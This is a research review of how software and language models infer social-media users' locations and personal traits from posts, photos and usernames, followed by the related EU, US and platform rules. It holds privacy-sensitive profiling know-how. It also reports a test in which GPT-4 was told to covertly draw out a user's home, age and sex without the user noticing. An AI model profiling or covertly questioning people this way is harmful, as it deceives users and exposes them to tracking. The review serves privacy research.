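Which average matters depends on the use. An advertiser who wants to reach as many users as possible can accept software that works mainly in big cities, but a reporter looking for witnesses to a flood in a small town can't. Mourad and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Johnson and others, who tested a text method and a network method on users from American counties and found both significantly less accurate in rural areas. The benchmarks are weak there too, since more than a tenth of Han and colleagues' American test users had no listed city nearby.

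### Reddit users, with and without place names

Reddit has no geotags or location field, so software has to estimate a user's location from what they write, where on the site they post and when. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) estimates a home region for the people who wrote 527 million Reddit posts about race, age, sexuality and other social groups. The estimates were meant for comparing discussion between regions, so they are coarse. They place each user in one of the 50 US states, in Washington, DC, or in one of four regions covering the rest of the world. At best, the software would place someone who lives in the Americas outside the US in "Americas".

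The training data cover 119,019 users who had stated where they live, for example in reply to "where are you from". Hemmatian and colleagues removed posts with words such as "born" or "moving" and converted the place names to coordinates automatically. When they checked 100 of these users by hand, the state was right for 46 of the 51 Americans whose state they could verify.

The model combines two logistic regressions. One uses the words of a user's posts. The other uses the subreddits the user posts in and the hours at which they post, which hint at a time zone. The combined probability of a place $c$ is in effect

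$$P(c) = (1-w)\,P_{\text{words}}(c) + w\,P_{\text{activity}}(c),$$

where $w$ sets the influence of the second model. By the definitions used here, only the first model is content-based inference in the narrow sense.

The software first decides whether a user is American, then picks a state or a world region, and abstains if the evidence is weak. It names a state only if that state's score beats the runner-up's by at least 0.05. Otherwise, it labels the user only as American. Suppose the words give Oregon 0.30 and Washington 0.26, the activity gives Oregon 0.10 and Washington 0.20, and the weight on activity, $w$, is 0.2. Oregon then scores 0.26 and Washington 0.248, so the gap is 0.012 and the software does not name a state. Users with fewer than ten usable posts get no location at all.

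Hemmatian and colleagues tested the model on 11,875 users it had not seen in training. Because all of them had stated their location somewhere, they also repeated the test after deleting the names of cities, states and countries from the users' posts:

| Measure | Posts as written | Place names removed |
|---|---|---|
| American or not, macro-F1 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| World region, macro-F1 | 0.825 | 0.789 |
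| US state, macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.371 |
| US state, accuracy | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| Right state among the first five guesses | 91.1% | 75.4% |
| Median distance between the guessed and true states' centres | 0 km | 211 km |

Removing place names from Reddit users' posts barely affects how well Americans can be separated from others, but it cuts the macro-F1 for states by almost half. Salehi and colleagues had found a much smaller drop on Twitter when they removed names. The difference may be because the Reddit users were chosen for having named their home.

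The figures without place names are closer to what to expect for ordinary users, but they may still be too high. Hemmatian and colleagues describe removing the names only from the word counts, so a user who often posts in r/SeattleWA would still be easy to place. People who answer "where are you from" in public may also reveal more in their other posts.

The model also states a confidence, which is much too low for states. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compute

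$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. If 100 answers have a confidence of 0.2 and 75 of them are right, the error is 0.55. For the state labels, it was 0.57. With an accuracy of about 75%, the model's average confidence must have been around 18%.

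The confidence scores are always too low, but for the coarser labels, higher scores still go with more accurate answers. Accuracy on world regions rose from 53% for the least confident answers to 92% for the most confident, and a simple correction reduced the calibration error on the labels the software assigns from 0.11 to 0.007. For states, accuracy stayed between 73% and 83% whatever the confidence, so the score can't help users pick out the safe answers. Hemmatian and colleagues advise treating every state label as having the same error rate. About 77% of state labels are right for users who mention places, and about 52% for those who don't.

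In the full corpus, the model assigned a state to 1.7 million of 30.1 million authors (5.7%). The number of labelled authors per state correlates at 0.93 with state population, but small states are over-represented. Wyoming has 4.6 times the share its population would predict, and New Jersey has 0.48 times. Either people in Wyoming are more active on Reddit or easier to recognise, or many of the labels are wrong. If labelled users were distributed like the population, at least 78% of the Wyoming labels would be wrong. Training may contribute to the over-representation, because it gave rare states extra weight to stop the model from answering "California" too often.

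Hemmatian and colleagues also checked whether the labels are informative about groups of users. For each of the nine state votes on same-sex marriage between 2008 and 2012, posts about sexuality by users with that state's label rose more than in states without a vote, on average by a factor of 1.78. The check is partly circular, since people who discuss California's vote tend to write "California", which pushes the model towards that label. Still, it suggests that the labels can reveal regional differences even though many individual labels are wrong.

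### Users whom software cannot place

The Truth Social study is the clearest example of the coverage problem, since it identified a state for only a third of its users. Post text supplied few locations, partly because the researchers preferred profile data, but according to the published counts, it added little even for users whom profile data had not located.

The researchers tried the sources in order of reliability: profile data and other metadata, usernames, phrases in posts such as a remark about living somewhere, counts of the places a user mentioned, and finally friends' locations. Metadata and usernames left 135,755 users without a location. Most had never posted, but between about 37,900 and 46,400 had, depending on how many of the users located through friends had written anything. The text of the posts gave a state for only about 2% of those who had posted.

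Posts may contain more location information than this result suggests, because *Beyond the "Truth"* used phrase matching and counts, not a trained classifier like the one for Reddit. Its weaker sources probably also added doubtful locations. The researchers gave friends' locations a confidence of only 0.1 out of 1, yet 8,451 of the 63,951 locations depend on them. Without those 8,451, the share of users placed falls to 29%. Jurgens and colleagues got much better results from contacts on Twitter, probably because they used mutual mentions, whereas the Truth Social researchers collected at most 20 followers and 20 followed accounts per user.

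The shares of users placed in these studies vary widely, mostly with the evidence and the level of detail:

| Users | Evidence | Level | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2 million on Twitter, 2014 | Repeated geotags | Coordinates | 2.6% |
| The same users | Profile field, matched to a list | City | 3.4% |
| 1.6 million on Twitter, 2022–23 | Profile field, read by a language model | Country | 45% |
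| 30.1 million on Reddit, 2007–23 | Words, subreddits and hours | US state | 5.7% |
| 190,445 on Truth Social, 2024 | Mostly profile data | US state | 33.6% |

The Reddit figure understates what the software can do, because many of the authors are not American and could never receive a state.

### What X's country label can check

Since November 2025, X has shown a country label on a profile page called "About this account". It bases the label on IP addresses, which outside researchers don't have. X flags the location as possibly inaccurate if it suspects the user is on a VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere. Users can also choose to show a broader region, such as Africa, instead of a country.

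The label can show that an account probably runs from a different country than its profile claims, but it doesn't show why. An American who moved to Toronto and left "Ohio" in the profile looks the same as a Canadian who pretends to live in Ohio. Staff abroad may run a company's account. A VPN can make an American look foreign or a foreigner look American, and the warning doesn't show the true country. The label reflects where an account mostly operates over time, so a short holiday should not change it, but a long stay abroad might. If Kit taught in Leeds for a year, the label might change to "United Kingdom", and a reader would then pick the wrong Halifax.

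An estimate as broad as "North America" would be enough to rule out the Halifax in Yorkshire, but it wouldn't show whether someone who claims to live in Ohio is really in Canada.

In September 2026, Chuai, Renault and colleagues measured what happened when X's location label contradicted people's profiles, in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*. They started with 2.9 million users from three collections made before the label launched, because X shows only a profile's current location, which users might have changed once the label appeared. Language models picked out 261,250 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned American politics in their profiles. The researchers took 4,100 accounts whose label contradicted the claim and 4,100 randomly chosen accounts whose label agreed with it, then collected their posts and replies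 from seven weeks before the launch to fourteen weeks after.

They compared how the two groups changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups posted 20 times a week before the launch, and afterwards the accounts with matching labels posted 18 times. Without the label, one would expect 18 from the contradicted accounts as well. If they posted only 15.6 times, the label's effect would be 15.6/18 − 1, or about −13%. The statistical model estimates a coefficient $\beta$ and converts it into a percentage:

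$$\text{effect} = e^{\beta} - 1.$$

The contradicted accounts posted 13.1% less than expected ($\beta \approx -0.14$). The method assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and their trends did not differ significantly in the weeks before the launch.

The average number of reposts and replies per post did not change significantly. Account owners knew that anyone could see the label, but Chuai and colleagues suggest that few readers noticed it, because it appears on the profile page and not next to each post.

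The effect varied greatly by the location shown:

| Location shown | Accounts | Change in posting |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 915 | −29.2% |
| Asia | 1,069 | −24.4% |
| Australia and Oceania | 139 | −6.6% (not significant) |
| South America | 254 | −4.7% (not significant) |
| North America outside the US | 644 | −4.4% |
| Europe | 1,079 | −1.0% (not significant) |

Chuai and colleagues take this as evidence of deliberate deception. They argue that someone who claims to be American but posts from Europe or Canada may well have moved there, and that this is less likely for Africa and Asia. Fear of hostile reactions could produce a similar pattern. An honest user labeled as being in Nigeria may expect more abuse than one labeled as being in Germany, and the researchers warn that such labels can encourage regional stereotyping. Either way, more than half of the contradicted accounts were in regions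 where posting fell little or not at all.

Other evidence points to deception by at least some accounts. Before the launch, the contradicted accounts posted more misleading material and more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others, but they did not lean further left or right. Posting fell by 21.8% among accounts that had changed their username and by 8.3% among those that had not. It fell by 26.3% among accounts with a VPN warning and by 13.9% among those without one. Both VPN figures are larger than the overall fall of 13.1%, although a simple average of the two groups would lie between them, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than their exact size.

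Enforcement by X may account for part of the decline. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 125 of the 4,100 contradicted accounts and 14 of the others, but it doesn't publish suspension dates. These suspensions are probably too few to explain most of the effect. The effect may be larger than measured, because foreign accounts that used an American VPN without triggering the warning would have ended up in the comparison group.

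The study does not estimate how common false location claims are. Half of the 8,200 accounts had a contradicted claim because Chuai and colleagues chose equal numbers of accounts with and without one. They drew the candidates from collections of posts about the 2024 US election, requests for fact-checks, and misinformation about climate and vaccines, so the accounts are not typical of X users. The labeling rule also wrongly marks some claims as contradicted. X lists Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands separately from the United States, so 41 accounts from there counted as contradicting their claims to be in the United States, although both are US territories.

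## Language models that infer location from text and photos

The programs that located Twitter users had to learn from many people whose home locations the researchers already knew. A general language model needs no such examples because its training text already covers most of the world's towns, shops and customs. Anyone can paste a stranger's comments into a prompt and ask where the writer lives.

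In 2023, Staab and colleagues asked nine language models to guess eight traits of Reddit users, including where they currently lived. The test used 520 randomly chosen profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. All the comments came from 381 subreddits where people were likely to reveal such traits, including forums for nearly every US state and many large cities. The models received the comments and their dates but not the subreddit names.

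Two of the researchers created the ground truth by reading the profiles and recording the traits they could infer. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see the subreddit names, and for the hardest cases they could use a search engine, but not a language model. They kept 232 location labels that they were at least fairly certain of.

GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched 86.2% of the location labels (200 of 232) with its first guess. Across all eight traits, its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

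These figures measure agreement with two careful readers. When the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data a second time, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors may be the readers' own. A bigger limitation is that the test leaves out users whom the readers couldn't place, and they recorded no home for at least 269 of the 520 users. The prompt required three guesses for each trait and did not offer "unknown" as an option, so GPT-4 would probably have named places for these users too, but how often it would have been right is unknown.

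Some labels were also less specific than a city. If the readers had written only "United Kingdom", the answer "London, UK" counted as correct, so the 86.2% doesn't measure city-level accuracy and isn't comparable with the Twitter scores.

### Cost, anonymised text and later tests

The two researchers spent 112 hours on the labels. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes, about 240 times faster, and cost about $20. At $20 an hour, the researchers' work would have cost about $2,250, or $4.30 per profile compared with 4 cents for GPT-4. Part of the speed difference came from the script sending eight requests at once. With one request at a time, GPT-4 would still have been about 40 to 150 times faster, since a single request took 5 to 20 seconds and the researchers averaged 13 minutes per profile.

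Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaced places, organisations, dates and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool masks "Melbourne" but not "hook turn", a way of turning at junctions that is typical of Melbourne and revealed one writer's city. For the traits the tool was meant to protect, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The last two figures match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13, a difference of one guess.

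A chatbot can also ask questions to find out where a user lives. In 224 simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to find out a user's home, age and sex without the user noticing, and told another copy to play the user and avoid revealing this information. The first copy's top guess for where the user lived was right 60.3% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users.

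Nobody appears to have published a newer location score for the Reddit profiles. The researchers kept the profiles private to protect the users and released 525 invented comments instead. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world data for such research, and *Position* (2025) found that indirect inference of this kind made up only 5.8% of the published privacy research it counted. Other researchers have reused the prompt. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), for example, adapts it to test a defence. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a more careful prompt that allows the answer "Unknown", forbids guesses from stereotypes, and asks for the current home separately from the birthplace.

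### How a model combines weak clues

Suppose slackwater_kit's profile gave no location and the account had posted only these three remarks:

> Twenty minutes stuck at the rotary again.

> My niece starts Primary in September and has already picked out a pencil case.

> New-to-me wool coat from Frenchys. Four dollars.

People call a roundabout a "rotary" in New England and Nova Scotia. "Primary" is the first year of school in Nova Scotia, but it suggests primary school to a British reader. Frenchys is a chain of second-hand clothes shops in Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. Each clue fits more than one place, but only Nova Scotia fits all three.

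Naive Bayes, a word-count classifier, also combines clues by multiplying the evidence from each word, but that evidence comes only from how often the word appeared in each place in its training data. If "rotary" was twice as common in Nova Scotia as in Britain, "primary" was five times as common in Britain, and "Frenchys" was too rare to be included, the classifier would multiply 2 by 1/5 and favour Britain by 2.5 to 1. A language model can use the surrounding words to interpret "Primary" as a school year, and it may have learned about Frenchys from a local news story, even if its training data included no labelled user who shopped there.

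The guess still assumes that the niece lives near Kit, which the posts don't support. If she lives in Nova Scotia and Kit in Boston, two of the three clues still fit Kit, and the model could easily pick the wrong country.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example. A writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, crowds before the sunset prayer, and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. These details together point to Qatar. The writer also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school, which suggests an age of about 28 to 33.

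### Clues spread across posts and images

In all these examples, the clues are in the text. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SopriBench, a test in which the clues are scattered across captions and photos, and Argus, a program meant to combine them.

The study first examined 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese app Rednote to see how private details get into ordinary posts, for instance through a ticket, work badge or street sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro then invented 50 users with 28 traits each, chose which traits to expose, and wrote ten posts per user with the clues placed as incidental details. Seven people corrected the 1,569 generated images. The posts expose 781 traits, 63% of which can be inferred only by combining several posts.

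Counting right answers would treat "lives in Canada" and a street address as equally serious. Peng and colleagues therefore use a Privacy Exposure Score:

$$\text{PES} = \frac{\sum_j g_j s_j}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

For each exposed trait $j$, $g_j$ ranges from 0 for a wrong or missing answer to 1 for the most specific correct answer, and $s_j$ is the trait's sensitivity on a scale of 1 to 5. For a home address, the levels of specificity are country, province, city, district and exact address.

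Suppose these levels earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and Kit's posts expose a home address (sensitivity 4), an income (3) and an occupation (1). The software gets the occupation exactly right and gives no income. If it also names the right city, the score is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 4 + 0 \times 3 + 1 \times 1}{4 + 3 + 1} = \frac{3.4}{8} \approx 0.43.$$

If the model finds the street address, the score is 5/8, or 0.63. Plain accuracy is two traits out of three in both cases. Naming the right city but the wrong district also scores 0.43, and placing Kit in Halifax, Yorkshire, lowers the score to 0.13.

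Argus first briefly describes each post and image. It then lists possible conclusions, looks for evidence with text recognition and with web and map searches, and keeps undecided conclusions open in case a later post settles them. One invented user had photographed the name of a housing estate, but several cities have estates with that name. A later photo showed a district name and a notice about property-management fees. The district identified the city, and the notice suggested that the user was a resident, not a visitor.

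Argus scored 0.55. The strongest baseline, a single agent with the same tools, scored 0.44. The gap was largest for traits that required several posts:

| Where the clues were | Single agent | Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Text of one post | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Image in one post | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Text and image of one post | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Several posts | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Argus also made about six times as many model calls per user and took nearly twice as long, so the extra computing may explain part of the gap. When Peng and colleagues removed Argus's shared record of evidence, its score on clues from several posts fell from 0.56 to 0.38. When they removed the step that checks evidence, Argus identified more traits in some form (74% instead of 71%), but its overall score fell to 0.50 because its answers were less specific.

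Because the users are invented, the data can be published without exposing anyone, and it has the exact ground truth that the Reddit labels lacked. But the 0.55 does not estimate how much a typical account reveals. Every exposed trait has clues that the researchers checked for, whereas a real account may have none, or may have them scattered among hundreds of irrelevant posts. The clues were also chosen by a Gemini model, which Argus uses for difficult images, and that model may have picked associations that are easy for other language models to infer.

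The score also does not penalize false claims, because it counts only the 781 exposed traits and gives a wrong answer the same zero as no answer. Software that made up a religion for a user whose posts never touched on religion would not score any lower, though the mistake might harm that person.

### Locating photos

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. According to press reports cited in *Position*, people began uploading photos of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT in April 2025 and asking where the photos were taken, and its answers were often right. *GeoCloak* (2026) notes that deleting the coordinates stored in a photo's file does not prevent this, because signs and buildings remain visible.

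Three 2025 studies measured how well these models infer location from photos. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,602 Google Street View images, each taken within 10 km of a city's centre and facing a random direction. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 6,152 street scenes from 123 countries, chosen after poor images and those without clues were removed. It also used 2,929 photos that Google Maps users had posted of US restaurants, hotels, parks and other places, many of them indoors. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) used 300 Street View panoramas from the world's most populous cities.

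| Images | Leading model | Right city | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Street View images | o1 | 14.2% | 183 km | 681 km |
| Selected street scenes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 4.2 km | 216 km |
| User photos of US places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.4% | 150 km | 544 km |
| Panoramas from large cities | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% within 25 km | 1.1 km | 141 km |

Zhang and Cheng call the 1.1 km a standard deviation, but it must be the median, since 49% of the guesses were within 1 km. The rows use different images, so better models don't fully explain the rise from 14.2%. A panorama shows all four directions, and a large city has more signs and well-known buildings than a random road does. The photos of US places are probably closest to what people post, and the best model named the wrong city for about three quarters of them.

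Requiring the right city name can also count close guesses as wrong. On the selected street scenes, the median measured error was 4.2 km, but only 44.1% of the answers named the right city, perhaps because the model often gave a neighbouring town.

For comparison, eight volunteers, including Jay and colleagues, guessed the locations with little or no practice, and their median error was 3,737 km. Letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn the camera reduced its mean error by 30.6% over five guesses. Adding reverse image search results cut GPT-4o's city accuracy from 12% to zero, which the researchers blame on irrelevant results.

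### Why the median and the mean differ so much

Zhang and Cheng suggest that a model either finds a decisive clue, such as a station's name, or has to guess from general features. Given colonial Spanish architecture, a model might guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but it would have no reason to guess a point 200 km outside Mexico City. The errors are therefore mostly either small or huge.

Their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this explanation. If 81.7% of the guesses were within 25 km and the mean error was 141 km, the other 18.3% must have missed by about 660 to 770 km on average.

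Gemini 2.5 Pro's location errors were smallest when its stated reasoning cited stations, airports or bus stops, and next smallest when it cited written text. Errors were large when it cited vehicles, partly because Street View blurs number plates. Li and colleagues found that city streets and landmarks made a correct answer more likely, and that rural, natural and indoor scenes made it less likely. Both analyses rely on the models' own descriptions of their clues, but Jay and colleagues warn that these may not be the clues the models used.

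Stated confidence is little help in comparing how accurate models are. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest stated confidence of the ten models and o3 the lowest, although the two did about equally well on the street scenes.

### Newer models against expert players

The newest scores come from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, who tested 23 models on an offline copy of Street View. The models could turn, zoom and move along the street for up to 40 steps before answering. Forty-two of the locations came from the world finals of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene. A guess that misses by $d$ kilometres scores

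$$S = 5000\, e^{-10d/14917}.$$

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, compared with 4,770 for the better of the two finalists in each round. Mao and colleagues convert these scores into distances of 207 km and 70 km, which understate the average errors of both the model and the players because the score falls more slowly as the error grows. For example, if one guess is exact and another misses by 4,450 km, the scores are 5,000 and 253. Their average converts to 960 km, although the guesses missed by 2,225 km on average.

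The conditions also differed. The players had one minute per round but could place their guess on a map, while the models had more time but had to state coordinates from memory.

Many low scores come from missing answers. Across all models, 46% of attempts on championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model gave no location. On 80 other locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 when it answered, which implies it answered about 23 times. Even a guess on the wrong continent earns some points, so the scoring favours guessing over declining to answer, although in real use a wrong location can do more harm than none.

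### Recognising the photographer

Before general models could locate photos, researchers built specialised programs that learn from, or search through, millions of photos with known coordinates. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that these programs partly recognise who took a photo. In OSV-5M, a widely used collection of street images, 98.2% of the test photos came from accounts that had also supplied training photos. Photos from one account often share a camera and a region, so a program can locate a new photo by its resemblance to the account's earlier ones, without understanding the scene.

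Jiang and colleagues divided the collection again so that no account appeared in both the training and test photos. As a control, they removed the same number of training photos at random. PLONK, the previous leader, identified the correct country for 73.2% of photos with the control data and 46.6% when the accounts were separated. Random removal alone changed the accuracy of the tested programs by at most 1.24 percentage points.

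With the photographers separated, two general models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked first and second, and PLONK fell to fourth. The separation did not affect the general models, which use none of the training photos. Earlier rankings therefore probably understated the risk from general models for people who have never contributed to such a photo collection, which is most people. Some of the test photos may still have been in the general models' own training data, a problem that Li and colleagues raise about older photo collections.

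### Better results for some places than others

Li and colleagues compared accuracy across countries with more than 20 test images. Every model did well on the United States and Australia. The best models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country almost every time in North America, Australia and Russia, but accuracy dropped sharply in less represented countries. Among US states, accuracy was consistently high in California and Florida, although the researchers had sampled about the same number of places in every state.

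They attribute the pattern to training data, which contain more pictures and text about rich, much-photographed places. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the data. Russia's high score suggests that a distinctive script and landscape matter too. Wealth alone doesn't explain why Llama 3.2 11B, one of the weakest models, scored near zero in several Latin European countries.

Part of the pattern could also come from guessing common places, just as always answering "Istanbul" is correct for most Turkish users. A model that answered "United States" for every North American suburb would be right about all the American ones and wrong about all the Canadian ones, without being able to tell them apart.

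The benchmarks also have the fewest images from the places where models are likely to do worst. Jay and colleagues acknowledge having too few images from Russia, China and Africa and from rural areas, and the locations used by Mao and colleagues have similar gaps. Their averages may therefore overstate accuracy for the world as a whole. The evidence for text is even more limited, because the Reddit test drew many of its comments from forums for US states and cities in English-speaking countries.

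### Why a photo's location is not a home

All these benchmarks measure how well a model identifies the place a photo shows. The account's owner may not live there, or in the place a post was sent from. People often take photos because they are somewhere unusual, and an account may share pictures that someone else took.

Suppose a model places 82% of an account's photos within 25 km, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the panoramas, and 60% of the photos were taken near the owner's home. If the photos near home are as easy to place as the others, only about 49% of all the photos (0.82 × 0.60) will be both placed within 25 km and taken near the home. The 60% is hypothetical because none of these benchmarks uses accounts whose owners' homes are known.

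Several photos together provide more evidence of a user's location than one does, and a photo of a kitchen window or a regular bus stop provides more than a photo of a beach. A model still has to infer how the user is connected to a place. Peng and colleagues point out that a train ticket doesn't establish where someone lives, and that a photo of a campus gate doesn't prove that someone studies there. Their program requires supporting evidence, such as the property-fee notice, before drawing such conclusions.

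### Profiles from a username alone

In the tests so far, someone had to collect the posts first, but models that can browse the web may not need that help. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models only an X username and asked for the owner's age group, gender, social class and political leaning, but not location. The models could also read the profile descriptions, so the test did not measure inference from posts alone.

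The researchers created 48 accounts with invented owners. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each, and research assistants published them over 15 days. X suspended 21, leaving 27. The researchers also used the accounts of 1,384 people who had shared their usernames and described themselves in a 2018 survey, and treated those descriptions as the ground truth for these accounts.

GPT-4o, o3 and a web-browsing version of Llama 3 all retrieved content from the accounts and never refused. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as moderate to high. A model from the French company Mistral also answered the questions, but most of its answers were wrong. When the researchers asked it to explain, it replied that it could not access individual accounts. A model can therefore answer questions about a username without having read the account.

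With the invented accounts, which had little history, the models relied on the display name and profile picture to infer gender and politics, which biased their guesses. The bias largely disappeared with the survey accounts, whose owners had been more active. People who post little may therefore reveal less about themselves but be more likely to be stereotyped.

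## Rules, actual uses and who bears the risk

A guess about an account's owner is information about a person, even if it is based only on public posts. That person's protection depends on the country, the platform and who is guessing.

### Guesses as personal data in the European Union

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. An online identifier such as a username can be enough to make someone identifiable, so slackwater_kit's posts can be personal data even though nobody has named Kit.

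Under the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Recital 26 lists cost, time and available technology as factors. When identifying someone took an investigator days, a publisher could argue that interviews with the names removed were anonymous. That argument is weaker at the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid. Better software can therefore bring a collection of texts under the law even if the texts haven't changed.

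In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that pseudonymised data may be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. Web-searching agents give many more organisations the means to do so.

The EU's definition of personal data may still change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission proposed that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The EU's data protection authorities objected, partly because of the effect on pseudonymised data. The member states kept the existing definition in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

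The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their "location or movements". Using software to guess a user's home town fits this definition. Profiling is legal if the organisation has a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests and rights do not override.

Suppose a marketing firm in Dublin collects Kit's posts and wrongly records that Kit lives in Halifax, Yorkshire. The regulation applies even though Kit lives in Canada, because the firm is established in the EU. Article 14 requires the firm to tell Kit about the record within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 16 Kit can demand a correction, and under Article 18 Kit can have the firm restrict its use of the record while it checks the accuracy.

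These rights help only if Kit finds out about the record. The firm may also ask for more proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. Kit could perhaps prove control of the account by sending a message from it, but correcting a wrong guess might require a pseudonymous user to reveal more than the guess did.

The regulation exempts a "purely personal or household activity", which may cover someone who privately pastes a neighbour's posts into a chatbot. The exemption does not cover publishing the answer openly online, under the Court's ruling in *Lindqvist* (2003). Police investigations fall under a separate directive.

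### Sensitive traits and public posts

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, along with data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. In case C-184/20, the CJEU had to decide whether the prohibition covers data that reveal such a trait only indirectly.

The case came from Lithuania, where the law required people who received public funds to declare their interests and those of their "spouse, cohabitee or partner", according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The declarations appeared online, and the authorities had sanctioned a man for not filing one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court ruled that data count as sensitive if someone can work out a sensitive trait from them by comparison or deduction. A spouse's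 name, for example, can reveal sexual orientation. Another law firm, Wiggin, says the Court reasoned that a narrower reading would treat some types of sensitive data differently from others. The CJEU's *Arrêt de la Cour dans l’affaire C-184/20* (2022) also announced that the Lithuanian law broke EU law, because such a rule must balance transparency against the rights of the people concerned.

The ruling covers a language model that infers Kit's religion from remarks about Sunday mornings, because the model is deducing sensitive information from posts. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an ordinary archive of posts. A capable model could deduce something sensitive about most people from a long enough history, so a literal reading could make most social-media archives sensitive data, and more would qualify as models improve.

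In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the Article 9 prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the organisation was looking for it. The prohibition therefore covers a false label of "Catholic" as well as a true one.

One of the ten exceptions is for data "manifestly made public by the data subject". In the same judgment, the Court said the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website does not meet that standard. A post on an open account may meet it, but only for what the post discloses. If Kit wrote "back from Mass", Kit would have made public that slackwater_kit goes to Mass, but not that a particular named teacher does, because someone would have to match the account to the teacher to learn that.

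In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court similarly held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation in a public panel discussion did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation from outside its platform. Neither case concerned traits that software infers from posts, so it is still uncertain how far the exception covers them. Even where the exception applies, it lifts only the Article 9 prohibition, and the organisation still needs a lawful basis.

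### Public posts in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits government searches, but the Supreme Court held in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that it does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". A police officer can therefore generally read Kit's posts and draw conclusions from them without a warrant.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) might eventually limit how police use software that infers people's locations from their posts. The Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone-location records because such records reveal so much about a person's life. A lawyer could argue that reconstructing someone's movements from hundreds of posts reveals as much. The counterargument is that phones create location records automatically, whereas people choose what they post.

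Limits on companies come largely from state laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made available to the general public. Kit's posts would fall outside that law but would stay protected under the GDPR. The California law may still cover guesses a company makes from them. In a 2022 opinion, which courts don't have to follow, California's attorney general concluded that inferences a business draws to build a consumer's profile are personal information even if they are based on public sources, so the consumer can ask to see them.

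### What X and the AI companies forbid

X adds contract terms for anyone who collects posts through its programming interface. Its *Developer Policy* restricts "off-X matching", which means linking a username to a person, household or device outside the site. Without the user's opt-in consent, a developer may use only information that the user supplied directly or that is public, and only in ways the user would reasonably expect. X's *Restricted Use Cases* tells developers not to make a link that would surprise the user, because people should feel able to keep a "separate and, if they choose, pseudonymous identity".

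X's definition of public data includes posts and outside resources such as a professional association's membership list. Lermen and colleagues used the same sort of evidence to match accounts to people. But the owner of a pseudonymous account would nearly always be surprised by such a match, so the test of what users expect should rule it out. The test would allow more for an account that gives its owner's name and employer.

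The same two documents cover most of the other uses that earlier sections described:

| Use of X data | X's rule |
|---|---|
| Inferring a user's health, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Forbidden |
| Analysing such traits in aggregate, with no usernames or IDs stored | Allowed if otherwise lawful |
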